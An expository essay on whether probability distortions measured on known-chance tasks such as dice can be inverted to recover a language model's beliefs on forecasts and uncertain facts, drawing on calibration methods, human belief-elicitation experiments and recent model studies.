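# Whether confidence distortions measured on known-chance tasks transfer to ambiguous questions

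## Fitting a confidence map on known chances and inverting it

When asked for the chance that a central bank raises interest rates next month, a large language model might answer "35%". Such numbers are often too close to the middle of the scale or too close to its ends. A confidence map is a curve that describes this distortion. One way to fit the curve is to ask the model about games of chance, where the correct probability can be found by counting, and compare its answers with the correct ones. Inverting the curve gives a correction that researchers can apply to questions where nobody knows the correct probability. It is less clear whether the corrected numbers are the model's beliefs.

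In a known-chance task, the set-up fixes the correct probability, as with a dice roll or a draw from an urn whose contents the question describes. An open question, such as a forecast or an uncertain fact, is about the world and has no agreed probability. Economists make nearly the same distinction between risk and ambiguity. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, defines risk as uncertainty over outcomes with known probabilities, and ambiguity as uncertainty about the probability distribution itself.

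Fitting a confidence map on known chances is appealing because an open question resolves only once. Suppose a model gives rain in Lisbon tomorrow a probability of 0.70, and it rains. The rain is consistent with 0.70, but also with 0.55 and 0.95, and a dry day would not have refuted any of them. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty by simulating small worlds and describing cases from them in ordinary prose, so that the researchers know the exact probability but the model does not. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and three customers who bring in most of its revenue. Given what the memo reveals, the chance of default within a year is exactly 0.123, a figure that isn't available for any real company.

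### From dice to forecasts

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write known-chance tasks that cover the range from near 0 to near 1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) has a typical item, the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. An urn with 90 red balls in 100 supplies a high one.
2. Put each task to the model several times and record the stated probability, meaning the number it reports before any correction.
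3. Plot stated probability against true chance and fit a curve. The curve estimates the reporting map, which is the function that turns a belief into a stated probability.
4. Invert the curve, so that it runs from stated probability to estimated belief.
5. Ask the model open questions and pass its answers through the inverted curve.

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so step 3 uses the true chance in its place. This is reasonable if the task is so easy that the model is very unlikely to get the odds wrong. If the model does miscalculate, the substitution fails because the curve mixes the arithmetic error with the model's reporting habits. If a model correctly works out a chance, such as one in six, and reports that number, the curve is a straight diagonal and inverting it changes nothing.

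The task must also ask for a probability rather than a die roll. When Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 to roll a die in *Certain but not Probable?*, it answered 4 in every sample. The probability on that answer was about 0.96 under the plainest wording.

Most of the work on curves of this kind uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, 0.90 has 2.20, 0.10 has −2.20, and 0.99 has 4.60. The scale stretches out the ends, where the step from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of being wrong. (It has no place for 0 and 1, so a researcher has to nudge such answers inwards before fitting.) A linear-in-log-odds map is a straight line on this scale:

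logit(s) = g · logit(b) + c

where b is the belief, s the stated probability, g the slope and c a constant. A slope below 1 pulls reports towards the middle, and a slope above 1 pushes them out to the ends. The constant tilts everything one way: with g = 1 and c = 0.5, a belief of 0.50 comes out as 0.62.

The form comes from research on people. In *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, Zhang and Maloney (2012) found that adjusting only its slope and constant was enough to capture distortions of probability and frequency well across visual estimation, memory and decisions under risk. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) groups it with rival curves, including those of prospect theory, the standard descriptive theory of risky choice, and treats a variant that cuts off the log-odds at fixed limits as the most quantitatively successful account so far.

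Suppose g = 0.7 and c = 0. A belief of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82, so the model states 0.82. Inverting the map means taking the log-odds of the stated number, subtracting c and dividing by g, which gives 2.20 again, or 0.90. The same map turns the one-in-six chance of a six into a stated 0.24 and a belief of 0.99 into a stated 0.96, and it leaves 0.50 unchanged.

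Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, did something very close to this with two small OpenAI models. The scenarios came from a simulation with three possible states, whose rules determined the exact probability of each state given the evidence. Dixon took the probabilities that the model assigned to a few set phrases, rather than a number it wrote out, and fitted a linear map in log-ratios (the counterpart of log-odds for more than two outcomes) on 240 scenarios. On 100 held-out scenarios, the map recovered the exact probabilities with an average Jensen–Shannon error of about 0.04 for either model, where zero means that two distributions agree. So a map can be fitted on known chances and inverted with some success. But the test scenarios came from the same simulation, and Dixon holds that a new domain needs new validation. Dixon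 also disclaims any access to a model's "true belief", and the map's target was the correct probability from the simulation.

### Chance, belief and frequency

Much confusion about corrected confidence comes from failing to distinguish the true chance of an event, the model's belief about it, and how often such events happen when the model states a given number. The memo about the healthcare company illustrates the difference. The true chance of default is 0.123. Suppose the model gives too much weight to the three large customers and believes the chance is 0.30. With g = 0.7, it will state 0.36. Suppose also that a fifth of the companies for which it states 0.36 go on to default. Then the three quantities are 0.123, 0.30 and 0.20 respectively, and the stated 0.36 is different from all of them.

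Belief is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means the probability that guides the model's answers and choices, if there is one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat it as a hidden number that influences many outputs. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and some for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and tested whether a single number per case could predict the replies. On this account, a stated probability is a noisy measurement of the belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates a model's credence, which nobody can read directly from its weights, from the estimators that approximate it. To set the scale of the hidden number, Smolin and Wilder assume that stated probabilities scatter around the belief itself, which amounts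 to a reporting map with g = 1 and c = 0. The dice procedure is meant to measure g and c.

Frequency is the easiest of the three to observe, given enough questions, and the usual measures of confidence are based on it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen or the answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated system that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right.

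Expected calibration error measures the shortfall. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If 60 answers with 0.90 confidence are right 75% of the time, and 40 answers with 0.60 confidence are right 55% of the time, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05 and the error is 0.11.

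A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A model that states 0.5 for an answer that proves right scores 0.25 on it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives 0.1875 as the expected score for blind guessing among four choices with a stated confidence of 0.25. The score is also "proper", which means that a model minimises its expected score by stating its actual belief. Inversion can still be necessary, because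 this incentive affects the model only if training rewards the score, and even then it is weak near the optimum. A model with a belief of 0.90 expects a score of 0.090 if it states 0.90, and 0.096 if it states 0.82.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a model is reporting what it believes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

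### The reporting map and the recalibration map

A recalibration map is a function that turns stated probabilities into observed frequencies. To fit one, a researcher needs labelled outcomes, meaning questions that have resolved or answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling, the simplest kind, divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant. With a slope of 0.5 and a constant of −0.4, 0.90 becomes 0.67. Guo and colleagues describe both for the internal scores of image and text classifiers, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies them to confidence that a model writes out. The constant matters when confidence is shifted up or down across the whole scale. If a model's answers at 0.50 are right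 only 35% of the time, temperature scaling can't correct the error, because it always leaves 0.50 at 0.50.

Forecasting systems use the same method in the opposite direction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) multiplies the log-odds of its language-model forecasts by the square root of 3, about 1.73, which moves a forecast of 0.70 out to 0.81.

All this looks a good deal like inversion, and algebraically it is the same thing. Solving the linear-in-log-odds equation for the belief gives

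logit(b) = (1/g) · logit(s) − c/g

which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/g and a constant of −c/g. A reporting slope of 0.7 calls for a correcting slope of 1.43, and the 1.73 in *AIA Forecaster* is what one would use to undo a reporting slope of 0.58. So the formula cannot show whether a given correction recovers beliefs or matches outcomes. That depends on what the researcher fitted it to.

The distinction hardly matters for dice. If the model believes that a six has a one-in-six chance, its belief matches the observed frequency, so the same curve recovers both. On open questions the two curves can differ, because the belief itself may be wrong. Suppose the model states 0.82 for a large batch of forecasts, its reporting map is the one used before, and 75% of the events happen. The inverted reporting map gives 0.90 and the recalibration map gives 0.75, and both are working as intended.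 The model was overconfident, and its tendency to shade numbers towards the middle hid part of the excess. The recalibrated 0.75 is the better forecast, but 0.90 is the better estimate of how sure the model was, if the map fitted on dice still holds. Better forecasts after a correction are therefore not, on their own, evidence that the correction has recovered the model's beliefs.

Slopes from different papers need to be read with care for the same reason. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) fits a linear-in-log-odds curve to the judgments of 300 novices on whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer, and finds average slopes of just under 0.3 at the start. The curve runs from stated probability to outcome, so these slopes mean that the novices' stated probabilities were much too extreme. Leaving aside the small constant, a stated 0.90 went with a true frequency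 of about 0.65. In a reporting map, the same slope would mean that the novices were far too timid.

Guo and colleagues also assume that a recalibration map is fitted and tested on questions from the same distribution. A difference between the two sets is called a domain shift, and going from dice to elections is a large one. Even smaller shifts cause problems. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives each source of forecasting questions its own offset, because its model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. A borrowed map can also make forecasts slightly worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the factor of 1.73 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

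### Verbalized and logit confidence

The stated probabilities discussed so far are verbalized confidence, which the model writes out as text. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked for 952 minus 55, answers 897, and gives a confidence of 61%. Logit confidence comes from the probabilities the model computes for its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) uses prompts for both kinds. One prompt asks a multiple-choice question and allows only a single letter in reply. If the model puts a probability of 0.70 on the token "B", its logit confidence in B is 0.70, even if it would have stated a different number. Another prompt asks for the letter together with a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, which is verbalized confidence. A third shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct, and the logit confidence is then the probability on the token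 "True".

Outside multiple choice, token probabilities measure uncertainty over wording as well as over facts. In an example of Dixon's, a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so the relevant probability is their sum, 0.60. Verbalized confidence avoids this problem, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it mixes whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. Inversion is meant to remove the effect of inaccurate expression, leaving only whether the model registers its uncertainty. Token probabilities and verbalized confidence can disagree about the same answer, and a map fitted on one may not fit the other.

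### Three views of the inverted number

On the reporting view, a model has a belief about each question and a single reporting habit distorts them all, so a map fitted on dice will also undo the distortion in a forecast. On the source view, the distortion depends on the source of uncertainty, meaning a group of events whose uncertainty arises in the same way, such as one urn or one city's temperature. This view gives no reason to expect a map fitted on dice to correct much else. On the no-single-belief view, no one probability underlies a model's various answers, so inverting the map returns a number that corresponds to nothing in the model. The views differ on four points: what must hold for an inverted map to return a belief, whether models treat a known chance and a gap in their knowledge alike, whether recalibration survives a change of domain, and whether verbalized and logit confidence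 share one distortion.

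## The view that the distortion lies in the reporting and carries over

The best evidence for the reporting view comes from an experiment on people. In *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) corrected each participant's judgments about stock prices using the same participant's judgments about dice. The setting was very favorable to the method because the person, session, screen and payment table stayed the same, and only the subject of the questions changed.

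### Stock prices and dice

Participants gave the chance that a statement was true, in whole percentages, and a printed table converted each judgment into points. *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, illustrates the table with the statement that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. A judgment of 30% earns 5,100 points if it snowed and 9,100 if it did not. A judgment of 100% earns 10,000 points if it snowed and none if it did not. This is a quadratic scoring rule, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Before starting, participants worked through a thought experiment about 100 Marches, 35 of them with snow. Giving 30% every year would earn 770,000 points, while giving 35% would earn 772,500, the highest total possible from repeating one percentage.

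The experiment had 120 statements. Each of the first 100 came with a graph of a real Amsterdam stock's price from January to June of a past year, and participants judged the chance that the price on 31 December lay inside a purple area. Nothing identified the company or the year. The last 20 statements were about a roll of two ten-sided dice, which together give each number from 1 to 100 with equal probability; for example, one said that the outcome would lie between 1 and 25. After typing a number, participants saw what it would pay if the statement was true and if it was false, and could still change it, so they were choosing a bet as well as stating an opinion.

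Offerman and colleagues ran three versions. In ONE, they drew one statement at random at the end and paid only for that statement, at one euro per 500 points. In ALL, they added up the points from all 120 statements and paid one euro per 60,000. A perfect score was worth €20 in both versions, but in ALL participants could earn no more than 17 cents from any one statement. ALLnp kept the payments of ALL but dropped the word "probability", so participants just reported a number.

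### How a dice judgment corrects a stock judgment

A quadratic rule rewards honesty only if the participant cares about the average score and nothing else. Someone with a belief of p who reports r expects a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of

p · (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) · (1 − r²)

The slope of this expression in r is 2p(1 − r) − 2r(1 − p), which is zero when r equals p, so the expression is highest there. But most people also dislike risk. In ONE, a participant who had given 90% to the statement drawn for payment received €19.80 if it was true and €3.80 if it was false. A report of 80% would have paid €19.20 or €7.20, and a report of 50% would have paid €15 for certain. A cautious person who believes the statement is 90% likely to be true may well prefer to report 80%.

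Economists describe such attitudes with two curves. A utility function U gives the value of a payoff to the person, and it flattens out if each further euro is worth less than the one before. A weighting function w gives the influence of a known chance on a decision. Typically a 10% chance counts for more than a tenth and a 90% chance for less than nine-tenths. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that virtually all current theories of choice evaluate a bet with two possible payoffs in the same way. They multiply the utility of the better payoff by a decision weight W, multiply the utility of the worse payoff by 1 − W, and add the two. For a report above 50%, the better payoff comes when the statement is true. Choosing r to make the sum as large as possible then gives

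W = r / (r + (1 − r) · U′(1 − (1 − r)²) / U′(1 − r²))

where U′ is the slope of the utility function. The last step is to undo the weighting, so that the corrected probability is B = w⁻¹(W).

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues work this out for particular curves in *Appendix E. Algebraic Elaborations*. In one of their examples, w leaves every chance as it is and U′(x) = 0.26 · x^(−1.26), which describes a decidedly cautious person. This person's reports of 60%, 70% and 80% correct to 0.68, 0.83 and 0.93. They also give the inverse for weighting functions of the form w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65 and β = 1, this function turns 0.90 into 0.79 and 0.10 into 0.18. If the cautious person also has this weighting function, the decision weight of 0.83 behind a 70% report comes from a probability of 0.93, so the two sources of caution can add up to a large correction.

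With dice, the experimenter can skip most of the algebra. Suppose a participant reports 70% for one of the stock statements and also for a dice statement with a true chance of 0.80. The same table sets the payoffs for both, so on this theory both statements carry the same decision weight, and the corrected number for the stock statement is 0.80. The experimenter doesn't need to measure U or w, because they affect both reports equally. In practice, twenty dice answers leave gaps and contain slips, so the experimenter fits a smooth curve through them. The idea of correcting reports for risk attitudes predates 2009. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) proposed a correction for risk attitudes and probability weighting together.

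### The two-stage model

The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed a two-stage model of decisions that explains why the dice curve might hold for other events. People first judge how probable an uncertain event is, then distort that judgment just as they would distort a known chance. In symbols, W(E) = w(P(E)), where P(E) is the judged probability of the event E and w is the distortion. The judgment itself can be wrong, since someone may know little about stocks or overestimate the chance of rain, but a person applies the same w to every event. An experimenter can therefore measure w with dice, where P(E) is obvious, and then use it to infer P(E) for a stock price from the observed W(E).

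This is the purest form of the reporting view. The judged probability P corresponds to the belief, and w corresponds to the reporting map.

There is a difficulty in taking the model over for language models, though. Fox and Tversky use w to explain choices, such as how much someone will pay for a ticket that wins if it rains. To learn P they simply ask. On their account the number that a person states is therefore the first-stage judgment, before w has acted on it, and there is nothing to invert. Most questions to a language model ask for a number and attach no payoff to it. A supporter of the reporting view has to hold that the stated number passes through a second stage of its own. That may be so, but the evidence for it cannot come from betting behaviour alone. (Defenders of the source view go further and deny that w is the same curve for dice and for stock prices.)

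### What the correction removes and what it leaves

The subtitle of the 2009 paper describes correcting scoring rules "for risk attitudes", and the bias from these attitudes cancels out when a dice report and a stock report coincide. An attitude to unknown chances does not cancel out, because only the stock question involves them. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the price ended in the purple area, but distrusts bets on stocks and would be equally willing to bet on a known chance of 0.62. The corrected number is then 0.62. If the same participant gives the opposite statement a probability of 0.30 but treats it like a known chance of 0.24, the two corrected numbers add up to 0.86 instead of 1.

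The correction leaves attitudes to ambiguity in place, which Offerman and colleagues don't regard as a defect. They recommend their method to economists who want to measure those attitudes. Kothiyal and colleagues likewise describe their version as identifying "subjective beliefs (including ambiguity)". So the corrected number is a belief only if the person is neutral about unknown chances. Otherwise it is the known chance that the person would treat as equivalent, which helps predict choices but is not the person's belief.

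A language model asked for a forecast has no money at stake, so a supporter of the reporting view could argue that it has no reason to avoid unknown chances and would not show the leftover bias. This seems fair, but by the same reasoning the model has no reason for caution over payoffs, which is the main thing the dice correction removes in people. Even for people, the curve depends on the payment scheme as well as the person. Caution should matter far less in ALL, where a statement is worth at most 17 cents, than in ONE, where it may decide the whole €20, so a curve fitted in ONE should overcorrect the judgments in ALL. Only the logic of the method carries over to language models, and a supporter must find another cause for the distortion in them.

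The human procedure also has limits around the middle of the scale. Suppose a participant gives an event a decision weight of 0.45 and its complement a weight of 0.40. Weights that add up to less than 1 are typical of pessimistic people. A report of 50% pays 0.75 for certain. If the participant moves the report up slightly, the payoff rises by about that amount if the event happens and falls by about as much if it doesn't. The gain has a weight of 0.45 and the loss 0.55, so moving up is a net loss. Moving down is worse, because the gain then has a weight of 0.40 and the loss 0.60. The participant therefore stays at 50%, as would anyone whose two weights are both below one half. Kothiyal and colleagues call this an identification problem, since many beliefs lead to the same report and the original belief can't be recovered from it.

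The dice judgments in the 2009 experiment show some of this bunching. The 93 participants said exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, compared with the 5% that true reports would have produced. Kothiyal and colleagues note, however, that the loss of discrimination near the middle was not prominent. They propose a different payment scheme that removes the flat stretch by always paying more for the event than for its complement, but they did not test it on participants.

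The original payments also give no decision weight for events less likely than their complements. Offerman and colleagues fill in that half of the scale by assuming that a person's beliefs in an event and in its complement add up to 1, which makes the correction symmetrical around 0.50. For a linear-in-log-odds map, this means setting the constant c to zero, which would be unsafe for a language model that leans towards "yes".

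### Whether the corrected numbers are better

Researchers cannot observe a participant's true belief about a stock price, so they have to test the correction indirectly. One test is additivity. Suppose a participant believes that each of two non-overlapping price bands has a probability of 0.30. The participant should then believe that the price ended in one band or the other with a probability of 0.60. If the reporting map has a slope of 0.7 in log-odds, the participant states 0.36 for each band and 0.57 for the two together. The separate reports sum to 0.71 before rounding, well above 0.57. Inverting the map restores 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60. If a correction makes reports additive in this way, that is evidence that it improves them, even when no one knows the true chances.

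Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, used this test to compare five payment mechanisms with unpaid questions. The beliefs concerned a simple two-player game. Correcting for risk aversion made reports under a scoring rule more additive, which is good evidence that part of the distortion lay in the reporting. They also found that unpaid answers were just as additive and accurate as paid ones, so the payments caused at least some of the distortion that the correction removes. However, paid reports better predicted the participants' own moves in the game. If a belief is the probability that guides a person's choices, that is a reason to prefer paid reports even though they were no more accurate.

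Additivity is only a partial test, because a map may make a set of numbers consistent with one another and still give the wrong set, and a person's beliefs may not add up in the first place. The starting assumption that people believe the chances they are told is also in some doubt. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) told bidders in an auction that the opponent's bid came from a uniform distribution, so that every bid in the range was equally likely. In a paid question about that bid, most participants put extra probability somewhere inside the range, and this held across seven versions of the experiment. The researchers found indicative evidence that these people had well-defined beliefs that differed from the announced distribution. If so, the reports were faithful, and a researcher who fitted a curve to them would mistake a false belief for a reporting habit and "correct" answers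 to other questions that needed no correction. A die is simpler than an opponent's bid, so the danger is smaller, but using known chances in place of beliefs still assumes that participants believed what they were told.

### A cause that does not depend on payment

The reporting view would be stronger if a single cause produced the same distortion in many kinds of question. Enke and Graeber (2019) argue in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that one does. They begin with four curves from separate fields of research, which show how people weigh known chances in gambles, how they weigh ambiguous ones, how their stated beliefs respond to evidence, and how their answers in economic surveys relate to correct probabilities. All four have much the same shape, too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

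Their explanation is that people often aren't sure what the best answer is, and know that they aren't. Enke and Graeber call this cognitive uncertainty. Someone who is unsure falls back towards a default, which in an unfamiliar situation is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. In the simplest version of the model, the answer is a weighted average,

a = λp + (1 − λ)d

where p is the correct probability, d is the default and λ is lower the more uncertain the person is. With two possible outcomes d is 0.50. If λ is 0.7, a probability of 0.90 comes out as 0.78 and one of 0.10 as 0.22. The formula gives a straight line rather than a curve. Enke and Graeber obtain the curve by adding that people find probabilities near 0 and 1 easier to think about than those in between, which their participants' own answers confirmed.

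They tested the idea in preregistered experiments with 2,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the gambles, participants first chose a one-dollar interval for the value they put on a lottery, such as a 75% chance of $20. They then used a slider to show the range in which they were certain the lottery's value to them lay. About half the time, this range was wider than the interval they had chosen. In the belief tasks, a computer picked one of two bags of coloured balls at known odds and showed participants one or more balls from it. Participants estimated how likely it was that the computer had picked each bag, and in 86% of cases they expressed some doubt about whether their answer was the best possible. Answers given with more doubt tended to be closer to 50:50, both across people and across the same person's answers. The same was true of survey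 questions about the stock market, inflation and incomes.

Two of the findings give the reporting view considerable support. First, people who were very uncertain in one kind of task also tended to be very uncertain in the others, so the amount of compression is in part a stable trait. Measuring it on gambles should therefore help predict how compressed the same person's economic forecasts will be. Second, the cause is unrelated to payoffs, so it could operate wherever someone has to turn information into a number, and perhaps in a language model as well. A model uses the same figures to write "70%" about an urn and about an election, and it learned to write both from much the same sort of text, so some of its habits with numbers may well be common to both.

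Other results from the same experiments count against a simple transfer. Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder by leaving the probability unknown, for instance anywhere between 0 and 0.2, or by drawing the probability itself at random from that range. Participants became more uncertain, and their valuations responded less to the probabilities. The distortion therefore kept its shape on ambiguous lotteries but had a flatter slope. Suppose the slope, λ, is 0.9 for dice and 0.6 for forecasts. A forecaster who believes 0.90 states 0.74, and inverting the dice map corrects this only to 0.77, which is less than a fifth of the way back to 0.90.

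The default can also change. When Enke and Graeber described a lottery as having ten possible states instead of two, without changing the payoffs, the whole curve shifted down, as expected if the default had dropped from 50% to 10%. A reporting map estimated from yes-or-no questions about dice may therefore be wrong for a forecast with ten candidates, even if the forecaster is no more uncertain about the forecast than about the dice.

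It is also unclear whether this compression happens in the reporting. In the bag experiment, the compressed answer is the participant's belief, or at least the only belief anyone has measured. A person who shrinks the result of a calculation towards 50:50 because the calculation might be wrong may really be less sure. Inverting the curve would then give the answer of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence, which the participant never believed. In the surveys, as Enke and Graeber point out, participants may also lack relevant information. Someone who does not know the inflation rate can sensibly stay near the middle.

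### A decision model with three kinds of answer

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) comes closest to carrying out the whole procedure on an AI system. It studies Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. A program sends Jev a description of a situation with a question of a fixed type, and Jev returns probabilities rather than text. The study tested these probabilities on Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 renderings of 92 problems with exact answers. The problems range from stated probabilities and simple counts to Bayes' rule and chains of evidence. A problem might describe 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another and ask about one picked at random. Another rendering of the same problem multiplies the counts by 100 or puts them in a table.

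Porcedda asked about each proposition with all three of Jev's answer types. Noul returns a probability that the proposition is true. Choice returns a probability for each option in a list, in this case "True" and "False". Score spreads probability over an ordered scale, here ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". To get a single number from Score, Porcedda gave the levels values from 0 to 1 in equal steps and took the average. Porcedda measured success by overlap, which is 1 minus the distance between the returned probability and the exact one. For comparison, Porcedda ran SemIf, an open-source system that gives only Choice-style answers. Every figure is based on ten runs per item.

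| Answer type | Mean overlap with the exact probability | Mean difference between equivalent renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.886 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.764 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.629 | 0.117 |

Choice was by far the least accurate of Jev's answer types, but its errors followed a pattern. When a proposition was more likely true than false, Choice tended to give it a very high probability. This is what we would expect if the reporting view were right. Noul and Score came close to the truth on the same items, so Jev had the information needed for a good answer, and something about the Choice format distorted it.

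Porcedda's hypothesis is that Jev's probability is divided among "True", "False" and "Uncertain", and that Choice drops the last share and scales up the other two. Let μ be the Score average, and let it stand for the share of "True". The share of "Uncertain" is μ^α · (1 − μ)^β, and Choice gives

f(μ) = μ / (1 − μ^α · (1 − μ)^β)

The best fit had α = 0.530 and β = 1.011 and accounted for 83% of the variance in the Choice answers. With these values, a Score of 0.10 becomes a Choice of 0.14, 0.50 becomes 0.76 and 0.80 becomes 0.97. The map raises all probabilities, with the largest increases in log-odds at the upper end, whereas human curves squeeze probabilities towards the middle.

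Applying the inverse of f raised Choice's mean overlap from 0.764 to 0.880 and its median from 0.771 to 0.903. Porcedda gives an example of how much this can matter. Choice assigns a probability of 0.632 to a proposition, say that a transaction is sound enough to approve. The program can act as if the proposition is true, act as if it is false, or pass the case to a person. A wrong action costs 100 and passing the case on costs 45. At 0.632, acting as if the proposition is true has the lowest expected cost, 36.8. The inverse map changes 0.632 to 0.400, which raises that expected cost to 60. Acting as if the proposition is false now has an expected cost of 40, so the program should do that instead.

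The same map allows a third decision. If one keeps all three shares (0.400 for "True", 0.367 for "Uncertain" and 0.233 for "False") instead of the single number, the probability lies anywhere from 0.400 to 0.767, depending on where the uncertain share belongs. A program that guards against the worst case should then pass the transaction to a person. The raw answer of 0.632 falls inside this range. Whether the correction is 0.400 or an interval is therefore a matter of interpretation, which better fitting would not settle.

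### How much Jev's map supports the reporting view

Porcedda fitted the map and scored the correction on the same items, and describes no held-out test. The risk of overfitting seems limited, because the map was fitted from Score answers to Choice answers without using the exact probabilities, so it could not simply reproduce them. It also has just two main parameters, fitted on 92 problems. Still, the gain from 0.764 to 0.880 was measured on the problems used for fitting, and a test on others would be worthwhile.

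Porcedda's design uses the Score answer in place of the belief, so the inverted map can at best return what Jev would have given under Score. The figures are consistent with this, since corrected Choice has an overlap of 0.880 and Score itself has 0.886. Someone who wants an accurate probability from Jev would do better to ask with Noul, which reaches 0.918 without any correction. Porcedda has found a stable relation between two of Jev's answer formats, which supports the reporting view because the same information seems to lie behind both. But this doesn't measure how far either format is from a belief, and Porcedda presents the model as a description of the answers, not as a claim about how Jev works inside.

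It is also odd that a suppressed "I don't know" would appear in these problems, where the chance follows from the description and only the outcome is unknown. By the fitted formula, the uncertain share is largest, at about 0.37, when the Score average is near 0.34. If Jev does have a suppressed third answer, it is using it for ordinary chance. The formula is also lopsided. If it also holds when the question is whether the proposition is false, an event with a Score of 0.40 gets 0.63 under Choice and its complement, with a Score of 0.60, gets 0.86, which add up to 1.49. A simple tendency to favour "True" would produce a similar pattern without a third answer.

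Switching between two equivalent wordings of a problem changed the Choice answer by 0.100 on average, and the wordings whose answers were furthest apart differed by an average of 0.181. A reporting map gives one stated probability for each belief. If the answer changes when 800 and 200 become 80,000 and 20,000, then either the belief has changed, although the evidence has not, or something besides the belief affects the report. The effect on the inversion depends on where the answer lies. Near the top of the scale, f is almost flat, and Choice answers of 0.97 and 0.99 correspond to corrected values of 0.80 and 0.90, so a change in wording that shifts the answer by 0.02 shifts the corrected value by 0.10.

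Every item in Sys1Cal-v1 has an exact answer that follows from the text, and Porcedda notes that the problems are synthetic and mostly follow templates. Porcedda did not apply the map to forecasts or uncertain facts, so the study covers fitting and inverting the map, but not whether it transfers to such questions.

### Dixon's semantic map

Dixon's calibration map recovered the exact probabilities in simulated scenarios left out of the fitting, a held-out test that Porcedda's study lacks. The procedure differs from the dice method in what it takes as the model's report. Before looking at any results, the researcher lists the phrases that express each possible state. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. The researcher then groups phrases with the same meaning and puts the probability of all unlisted wording in a separate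 group. A calibration map converts the probabilities of these groups into probabilities for the states. In Dixon's medical example, phrases meaning "urgent" have a total probability of 0.60, and after calibration the three possible states might have probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01. Dixon calls the full conversion from words to states a semantic map.

Keeping the unlisted wording separate matters because rescaling the listed phrases to add up to 1 can magnify errors. If their total probability is only 0.20, rescaling multiplies each by five, and an error of 0.02 becomes 0.10. Inversion can also magnify errors when the model uses nearly the same words for two quite different states of affairs. Dixon derives bounds for both effects, so a user can check in advance whether the recovered number will be stable. Work on verbalized confidence has mostly lacked such checks.

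On professional market commentary compiled from Federal Reserve data, the probabilities that Dixon derived from phrases did better than the numerical confidence that the same model printed. In the simulations, the uncertainty ranges around the recovered probabilities contained the exact ones about as often as they should. The estimates responded to changes in the evidence and changed little when Dixon paraphrased it, but they also depended on the order in which the evidence appeared. As with Porcedda's renderings, this makes it harder to treat the answer as a fixed function of a fixed belief.

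These results support the reporting view less than they appear to, because the map was fitted to the exact probability and not to the model's "true belief", to which Dixon claims no access. In Dixon's scenarios the model has to combine several pieces of evidence and may combine them badly, which is hardly possible with a single die. The map will then correct reasoning errors as well as reporting errors, at least where the reasoning errors are systematic, and the held-out score can't separate the two. The same problem would arise if one fitted a map to the exact answers to the harder problems in Sys1Cal-v1. Simple tasks are therefore better for measuring a reporting habit, even though they resemble forecasts less.

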